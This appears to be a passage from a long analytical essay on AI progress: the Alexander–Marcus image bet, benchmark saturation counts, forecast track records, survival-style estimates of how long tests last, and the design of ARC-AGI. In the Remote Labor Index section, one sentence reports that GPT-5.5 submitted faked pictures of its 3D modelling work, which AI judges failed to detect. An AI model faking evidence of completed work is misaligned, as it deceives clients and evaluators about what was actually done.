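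In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander claimed victory, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball pictures. Imagen would not generate people, so he had substituted robots, and he accepted one in a little hat as a farmer. He also noted that Google had announced Imagen in May, so a system able to win had probably existed before the bet.

Many readers disagreed with Alexander's marking, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human graders to AI developers, offered to check it. Ten graders judged each picture, and only the cat clearly passed. They split evenly on whether the best llama picture passed, partly because they disagreed about whether the globe on the llama's rear was a bell. Surge AI also showed people the pictures and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody who saw the supposed farmer guessed a farmer or a cathedral. This seems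 a good way to check a picture, since people who already know what should be there can easily see it. Alexander withdrew his claim.

Forecasters still expected Scott Alexander to win his bet soon. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the combined prediction of 85 users was a 90% chance that Edwin Chen of Surge AI would judge the bet won in 2023. No model won it that year. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that DALL-E 3 met the requirements for two prompts. It drew nine of ten cats correctly, but none of its llamas had a bell near its tail.

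The forecasters had a good record. In a contest of fifty questions about 2023, Metaculus beat 99.5% of the entrants (Alexander 2024, *Who Predicted 2023?*). A well-calibrated forecaster should still miss one in ten forecasts made with 90% confidence, so a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, underestimating how quickly models would improve on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge (*AI forecasting two years in*).

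By the end of 2024 the bet was close. A reader gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Then, on the agreed date, GPT-4o produced all five scenes at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The history in Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), together with the graders' reports, gives these scores:

| Date of test | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
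|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen | 0 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

The inductive argument did well here, but "soon" turned out to mean two and a half to three years. Alexander and the forecasters were right that the problem would be solved, but both guessed too early, and Alexander's original guess was only a few months. Either guess would have badly misled someone who needed a working product by the end of 2023.

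### Strings and general phenomena

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), agreed that Alexander had won the bet but objected to what he took the win to show. Alexander's victory post described the bet as a test of whether AI would "master image compositionality", but the bet's five prompts are a very small part of that. Marcus called this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then celebrates a much bigger one.

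Marcus had made the underlying point in 2022, when he wrote that he cared whether the general phenomena persisted, and not much about whether a model still failed on the particular strings of words that he and Davis had tried. This is an objection to the third premise. A failure on one specific prompt resembles many earlier failures that later models overcame, but the list of individual prompts that models now pass contains few cases comparable to unreliability across a whole class of problems.

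Marcus also thought the successes were suspect. The five scenes had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. A developer could also have paid people to make thousands of similar examples, which would fix the known problem without giving the model a general solution. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility when companies keep their training data secret. In 2022 Alexander had tried similar prompts of his own alongside the published ones, to check that OpenAI hadn't added the answers by hand, but he offered no such check for the five scenes.

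Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and some of the evidence for this comes from Marcus's own informal tests. GPT-4o did markedly better in them than DALL-E 2, and it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That scene wasn't one of the five in the bet, although it shares some elements with them.

By Marcus's account, he also found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. In one case, he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Four failures are poor evidence that a model can never draw a scene, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 53%. But they are excellent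 evidence that GPT-4o couldn't do it reliably, because a model that succeeded 90% of the time would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row.

Alexander also found that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a key-carrying raven on its shoulder. He compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, though he admitted that the model has access to the prompt throughout. He expects the problem to go away once models can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue.

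Rerunning tests that models once failed has given mixed results. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with strings but no bridge, eight months after it had included the bridge in all three attempts. But when asked for a coffee cup with many holes, it drew one full of coffee, though it agreed when challenged that the coffee would leak out. These prompts are hard because they contradict what the objects normally look like, and a model could well get better at arranging objects in a scene without getting better at drawing objects that differ from their usual form.

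Marcus predicted that people would still easily find such counterexamples at the end of 2027, because he thought large language models have inherent limitations. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him so far. Willison (2026) posted an impressive picture from the newer ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, which is harder than the horse riding an astronaut that Marcus had written about in 2022. But when Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked the same model for a spider without its left front leg, it removed the wrong leg, and attempts to correct it led to a spider with five legs. In August, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reported that AI systems still couldn't label diagrams.

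Marcus's forecast for 2027 could come true without showing that the limitation is inherent. Counterexamples could stay easy to find because people can invent new prompts faster than developers can fix old weaknesses.

### Moved goalposts and fair corrections

Alexander conceded from the start that passing Marcus's tests would not refute Marcus's larger thesis. Alexander's example was the chatbot ELIZA. If a user says "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA replies as if the conversation had just begun. A programmer could release an ELIZA 2.0 that doesn't make this mistake, and a critic could still say, correctly, that it has nothing like human intelligence. So a critic who proposes another test after a system passes the first isn't necessarily cheating.

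Critics can also dishonestly replace each test as soon as a system passes it, so that no result ever counts against them. People call this moving the goalposts. Marcus denies doing it and says his goalposts are all in *Rebooting AI*, a book he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2.

One way to judge a replacement test is to ask whether the reason for it would have applied whatever the result of the original. The worry about published prompts meets this standard because it applies to any prompt that has been public for years. Marcus had also raised it three years before Alexander won. A critic who had agreed that five correct pictures would demonstrate mastery, and who raised the training-data problem only after seeing them, would deserve much less patience.

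How much a pass or failure counts also depends on what the critic originally claimed. If the claim was that a system is unreliable, one failure on an easy prompt is some evidence for it and one success is almost no evidence against it, so it is reasonable to treat the two differently. But a single genuine success refutes the claim that a system can't do something at all, and the critic can't then ask for a hundred. After a pass, critics often switch from claiming that the system can't do the task to claiming that it can't do it reliably. The new claim may well be true, but it is weaker, and the critic should acknowledge the change.

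People who are optimistic about AI can also change a test's criteria after it is set. The image bet required every detail of a scene to be correct, and Alexander's robot in a little hat relaxed that requirement. The graders who rejected it were applying the original rule.

The usual remedy is to choose the test in advance, but it also has to be a test on which the two sides expect different results. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. Instead he gave his own forecasts, including a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks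 that even a GPT-10 built without new ideas would fail. Marcus named understanding whole novels and films, including when to laugh, and promised to admit his error on YouTube if a merely bigger GPT-3 managed it.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a more ambitious bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000.

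One of the tasks was to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. After a mathematician raised concerns, a footnote narrowed this to proofs whose background results are already in the computer libraries or within a limited amount of extra reading, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. This correction was fair because it was public, came long before the deadline, and mostly made the task easier for the side Marcus was betting against.

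Even so, a win for Marcus could be hard to interpret. Three of the ten tasks call for books, screenplays and discoveries worthy of the top prizes, so Marcus would win even if an AI did the other seven perfectly. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters initially gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". But Marcus is a party to the bet and made this estimate sixteen months before the deadline, and the terms also give credit for untried tasks that are feasible at modest cost.

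### How far a failure should move the odds

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failure should change someone's belief in a lasting limit. Suppose that before the test a person gives a 30% chance that systems of some kind have such a limit. If they do, they are certain to fail. If they don't, today's system is still 90% likely to fail, because it is an early one and the task is hard. After a failure, the probability of a limit is

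0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.32.

The failure has raised it from 30% to about 32%. It could hardly do more, since the person expected a failure either way.

Now suppose that the failure persists through ten years of serious effort, and that this had only a 10% chance of happening without a limit. The probability becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

So a long run of failures can be strong evidence of a limit even though the first one was nearly worthless. The same assumptions also give the chance that a system which fails today will have a successor that passes within the ten years. The results depend heavily on the starting belief:

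| Belief in a limit before the test | After a failure today | After ten years of failure despite serious effort | Chance of a pass within ten years, given a failure today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 34% | 84% |
| 30% | 32% | 81% | 60% |
| 60% | 63% | 94% | 33% |

The inductive argument concludes that today's failure is weak evidence of a limit and that a system will probably pass the test. The first conclusion holds in every row of the table, but the second depends on the starting belief. The person in the bottom row, who began with a 60% belief in a limit, should still expect the test to go unpassed. Reaching the second conclusion therefore requires a reason to start with a fairly low belief in a limit. The record of earlier passes can be that reason, provided that the new test is like the old ones.

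The 10% figure also holds only if people worked on the task. If hardly anyone did, ten years of failure might be 80% likely even without a limit, and belief in a limit should then rise only from 30% to about 35%. Developers have put a lot of work into making image generators follow descriptions, but it is much less clear that anyone has worked on spiders with a particular leg missing.

A critic can't make up for the small effect of one failure by collecting more from the same model. Ten failures would raise the 30% to about 55% if each were independent evidence, but a model usually fails similar prompts for the same reason. After the first failure, the other nine are almost as likely without a limit as with one. Keleher's habit of giving the same spider prompt to every new image generator is more informative, because each new model could pass where earlier ones failed.

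## How quickly tests have been passed

The strength of the inductive argument depends on how many of the tests AI systems once failed were later passed, and how long that took. Lists of particular prompts can't settle this, because people mostly write about the striking cases. Researchers have therefore counted what happened to large groups of benchmarks, and forecasters have checked their old predictions against later scores. The two main counts are both about half, but they count different things.

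### Counting saturated benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, many of them from the reports that large AI developers publish with new models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest that seem attainable. If the scores are bunched together at a low level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might spread them out again.

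To measure this they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

Here n is the number of questions, and SE estimates how large a gap chance alone could produce. The index is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation.

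The √n in this formula is unusual, because the standard error for a single score, as in the GPQA Diamond example, divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but it makes a big difference. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 85%, the index is about 0.80, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With n in place of √n, the index would be about 0.01. When the researchers tried this alternative on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five.

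By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. The often-repeated "nearly half" therefore depends on a technical choice that could reasonably have been different. It also isn't a count of tests passed, because the index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark would look saturated if five models all scored 30%.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years), but the trend was not statistically significant. The second figure is probably more useful for estimating how long a new test will last, because it means that over two-fifths of these recent benchmarks had stopped separating the best models before they were two years old. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of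 questions grows.

Akhtar and colleagues also tested some popular ideas for making benchmarks last longer. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Neither did hiding the test questions, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and several, including ARC-AGI, had resisted saturation for a long time. However, the groups differed in age, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of age from that of expert involvement.

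Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule. They gathered the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks and checked whether any of the companies' models had reached 80%. At least one model had done so on 27 of the benchmarks. An 80% threshold is arbitrary, but it is closer to what people ordinarily mean by passing a test.

Of the 25 unpassed benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The other two, both about understanding video, were the only ones to have gone unpassed for more than two years. Ten of the unpassed benchmarks and at most 27 of the passed ones dated from before 2025, so at least 27% of the pre-2025 benchmarks were still unpassed. Deveci and Ataman's statement that nearly all of them had been surpassed is therefore a bit too strong.

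They also noticed that scores often drop when someone introduces a harder benchmark in the same subject. The new questions may just be more difficult, or contamination may have inflated scores on the old ones. Either way, the number of benchmarks passed does not measure how many abilities AI has mastered. Marcus made much the same complaint about the image bet.

### Scores on three hard benchmarks

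Some of the benchmarks that people expected to last have seen very large gains. These are the best scores at various dates:

| Benchmark | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mid-December 2024 | 2% |
| FrontierMath | Late December 2024 | 24% |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | September 2026 | 94% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2026 | 38.3% |
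| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The rise on FrontierMath in 2025 looks very different depending on where one starts. Less than two months after the benchmark came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from about 2% to about 24%. Measured from just before that announcement, the score grew twentyfold by the end of 2025. Measured from just after it, the score didn't even double. A rate of progress calculated from two points can be badly wrong if one of them sits next to a jump like this. (Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, so scores from different dates may not cover the same problems.)

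Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts on subjects such as hummingbird anatomy and ancient Palmyrene script. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%.

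Choosing questions this way can make models appear to improve, for the same reason that Alexander's reruns of failed prompts did, but it can't explain much of the rise here. Models from early 2025 still scored 8% or less on the finished exam, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3% a year later.

Riemer and Peter say the higher scores mean only that models have become better at the kinds of question the exam contains, which developers had targeted. They are right to warn someone choosing a model for customer service, since 41% of the exam is mathematics. But their view seems too dismissive of the improvement, because the exam was built to measure how well models answer difficult expert questions in many fields.

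The Remote Labor Index is less like an exam. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects, which they collected from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the share of projects that the judges consider acceptable.

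The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the record rose from 2.5% to 4.17% and then, in July 2026, to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5. Part of the July improvement came from a new harness, in which one agent did the work and another reviewed it as a demanding client would. The reviewer sent the work back for changes until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

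US export controls interrupted the July test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would still have been 14.6%, well ahead of the next model's 8.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new record of 41.3% four months later. That is a large rise in 13 months, but clients would still have turned down more than half of the work.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI, which would have made the benchmark much cheaper to run. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its work, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. Relying on AI judges would have made progress look much faster than it was.

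### Forecasts made in advance

After a model has passed a test, it is easy to say that it was bound to happen. Forecasts written down beforehand are better evidence of whether anyone could have known. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
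|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(RE-Bench sets the score of the starting code at 0 and that of a human expert at 1.)

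These forecasts were good. The worst, for Cybench, was 20 points too low, apparently because some people ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The only clear overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified. While the survey was open, o3 raised the scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters who answered late had more recent scores to work from.

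The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of experts. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this sooner didn't forecast the benchmarks any better than those who expected it later, so someone can evidently predict next year's scores quite well without being right about where AI is heading.

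Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in that survey, next tried to predict tasks that nobody had turned into a benchmark. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her interim marking in August:

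| Task | Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | Her verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
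| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a typical wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a ten-minute film of film-festival quality | 20% | Not yet, but possible by December |
| Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |

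It was unclear whether AI had met Cotra's forecast about a maths paper. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra thought AI had met the forecast "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

Cotra gave five tasks an 80% chance of success by the end of December and five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes. By mid-August there were three, or four counting the paper, which is roughly on schedule. She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. She may well be right, but the tally alone doesn't show it, because it ignores how early each task was done and how close the others are.

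Planning a wedding is the clearest case of a task where AI lagged. A planner has to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and photographers, keep track of replies and arrange the seating, and a mistake in any of these can spoil the rest. Cotra expected weaknesses in reliability and judgement to matter a lot in a project of that size. She concludes that AI can't do it because it would obviously be profitable and she would have heard of the first AI-planned wedding. This is sensible reasoning, but weaker evidence than a failed test.

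The birthday party is even less certain. Cotra thought AI agents seemed to have every skill the job needs, but she had no documented example of one doing it. She suggested that they might manage it if someone put more effort into the harness, and spent more on running the model, than a child's party is worth, so nobody had much reason to find out. A task like this could stay on a list of things AI hasn't done long after AI became able to do it.

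Progress on office work has also been slower than exam scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and held them to the standard expected of an employee. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt, but this time the two leading models averaged 65% on the marking scheme. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and found that none met the employee standard.

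### Who expected too little

The forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted benchmark results well, but most other groups underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though Todd thinks that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

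Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It passed 32% before the end of 2025 and had nearly reached 97% by September 2026. The median forecast in the earlier survey, 40% by the end of 2025, was more accurate even though it was made several months before his.

One of Todd's mistakes, and an easy one to make, was not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A rise from 2% to 4% may therefore mean that the steep part is about to begin, even though the gain looks negligible.

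The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many critics of benchmarks shared that expectation, which was reasonable.

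Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but forecasts of AI companies' revenue were often much too low. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already at $100 billion by July.

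### Which tests get counted

All this makes the inductive argument look strong for benchmarks, but benchmarks aren't a random sample of the things AI can't do.

People who build benchmarks usually look for tasks that current models fail, and many also want scores to rise as models improve. Companies have little reason to report a test that every model gets completely wrong for years. Both of the large counts may therefore have missed tests on which models made no progress. Deveci and Ataman included only benchmarks that three companies had used, and Akhtar and colleagues required any benchmark they took from developers' reports to appear in at least five of them.

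Benchmarks also need answers that somebody can mark easily and consistently. This favours AI, because if a program can mark a task, developers can train a model on it by trial and error, with the marks as feedback. Planning a wedding is much harder to train on in this way, because the couple may disagree about whether the seating was good and there is only one attempt. Hong and colleagues list easy grading among the reasons benchmark scores have outpaced AI's economic effects.

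Cotra's list has a milder version of the problem, even though no program grades it. She says she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. A real job often includes working out what the client wants, and a precise description of the task removes that part.

Another common explanation is that popular benchmarks attract effort. Some of the survey respondents predicted rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies train their models to do well on it and advertise the results, but it was the only benchmark in the survey where progress clearly fell short of the forecast. Akhtar and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for a benchmark's age, neither citations nor appearances in company reports had a significant connection with saturation. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because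 nearly every benchmark in their sample was popular. Measuring the effect of attention would require including tests that hardly anyone has worked on.

These biases all make the record look better for AI than it would be for an arbitrary task. The record is still a mostly reliable guide to how soon models will pass a new science exam that they now fail. It is a poor guide to tasks like running a wedding or a small office, for which there are only a few comparable cases, most of them recent.

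### Allowing for young tests

A count of tests passed so far is also biased in the other direction, because it treats a test released last month as one AI has failed, though models have had little time to attempt it. In Deveci and Ataman's study, 23 of the 25 unpassed benchmarks were from 2024 or 2025, so models will almost certainly end up passing a larger share than the 52% they had passed at the time of the study.

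Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers followed them. It works equally well for tests. Suppose there are ten tests. AI passed four of them, when they were 1, 2, 2 and 4 years old. The other six have not been passed and are now 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 years old.

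The raw share passed is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Excluding unpassed tests under four years old raises it to 4 out of 6, or 67%, but introduces the opposite bias, because it counts a test that AI passed at age one and leaves out a one-year-old test that AI hasn't passed.

At each age at which a test was passed, the Kaplan–Meier method takes the tests that were still unpassed and under observation just beforehand and calculates the fraction that remained unpassed. It then multiplies these fractions together.

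| Age in years | Tests under observation | Passes at this age | Fraction left unpassed | Chance of lasting beyond this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 64% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 43% |

All ten tests reached age one, and AI passed one of them at that age. Two others are only one year old, so they have no later results to count, which leaves seven. AI passed two of the seven at age two. Of the other five, one is only two years old and another only three, which leaves three tests that reached age four. AI passed one of those three at age four. The estimated chance that a test lasts beyond four years is 9/10 × 5/7 × 2/3 = 3/7, or about 43%, so the estimated chance that AI passes a test within four years is about 57%.

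If a test has already gone two years without a pass, the same table gives AI only a 1 − 2/3, or about 33%, chance of passing it by the time it is four years old. This is lower than the 57% for a new test because the tests that were passed quickly are no longer in the comparison.

The 57% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten tests. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 16% to 98%. The estimate also assumes that AI will pass the young tests at the same rate as it passed the older ones at the same age. Without that assumption, the share passed within four years could be anywhere from 40%, if AI passes none of the four young tests in time, to 80%, if it passes them all.

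There are good reasons to doubt the assumption for real benchmarks. Designers now aim for harder tests, which should make new ones last longer. But models have also been improving faster, so a test released in 2026 may face as much progress in its first year as a test released in 2019 faced in several. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40.7% to 94% in about nine months, which suggests that, at least in mathematics, the faster improvement in models has outweighed the harder tests.

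People also stop running old tests. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it, and may also drop one that has become unfashionable. A test should count as unpassed only up to the last time somebody tried a strong new model on it. Otherwise a benchmark that everyone forgot in 2023 would look as if three more years of improved models had failed it.

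## A test designed to resist AI: the ARC-AGI series

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles around a theory of what AI systems lacked, so they are a harder case for the inductive argument than most benchmarks. His theory implied that bigger models of the same kind would keep failing the puzzles even as they passed other tests, which is what happened for about five years.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

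In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to judging intelligence by skill. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice, and the resulting program may be useless for anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this measure, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know about beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

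In simplified form, his formula takes the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is how well the system does on new cases of it after practising. The other terms need more explanation:

- Priors are the relevant information that a system has before it starts practising, as a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task.
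- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, on the same scale. Noise and repetition of what it has already learned don't count.
- Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much one would have to change the simplest program that handles the practice cases to make it handle the real ones, given what the system already knew.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly.

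Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2, the formula gives it a score of 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. If the second needs 0.5, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so it counts as half as intelligent on this task.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet therefore tried to control priors and experience through the test's design. He wanted the test to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance", and to assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people have from birth or early childhood. Core Knowledge includes simple geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers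 can be added and compared.

Chollet didn't claim that this was the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, seems about right in doubting that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, while accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

### A worked puzzle

The original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must construct the second from scratch, with every square correct.

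One of Chollet's own examples has a red object that moves until it touches a blue one. Here is a simplified version with grids of a single row, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Demonstration 2 | R · B · · | · R B · · |
| Demonstration 3 | B · · · R | B R · · · |
| Test | · B · · R R | ? |

Demonstration 1 fits the rule "move red three squares to the right". In demonstration 2 red moves only one square, so the distance must depend on where blue is. In demonstration 3 red moves left, so the direction must depend on blue too. The natural rule is that red slides towards blue until they touch, so the answer is · B R R · ·.

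Another rule fits all three demonstrations: put one red square next to blue and erase the rest of the red. That would give · B R · · ·. Most people wouldn't consider this rule, because they assume an object stays in one piece when it moves. That assumption is the kind of prior Chollet allows, and without it the puzzle has no single answer.

### What versions 2 and 3 added

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with about 30 seconds for version 1.

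ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, replaced the puzzles with 135 of the games described earlier. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Every game has to be new to the player, so *ARC-AGI-3* describes a check for games that are too alike. Two games fail the check if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. The 110 private games are also harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

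The scoring rewards efficiency. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human figure. A system that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, finishing only the first three with as many actions as people need earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, and finishing them with twice as many earns 10%.

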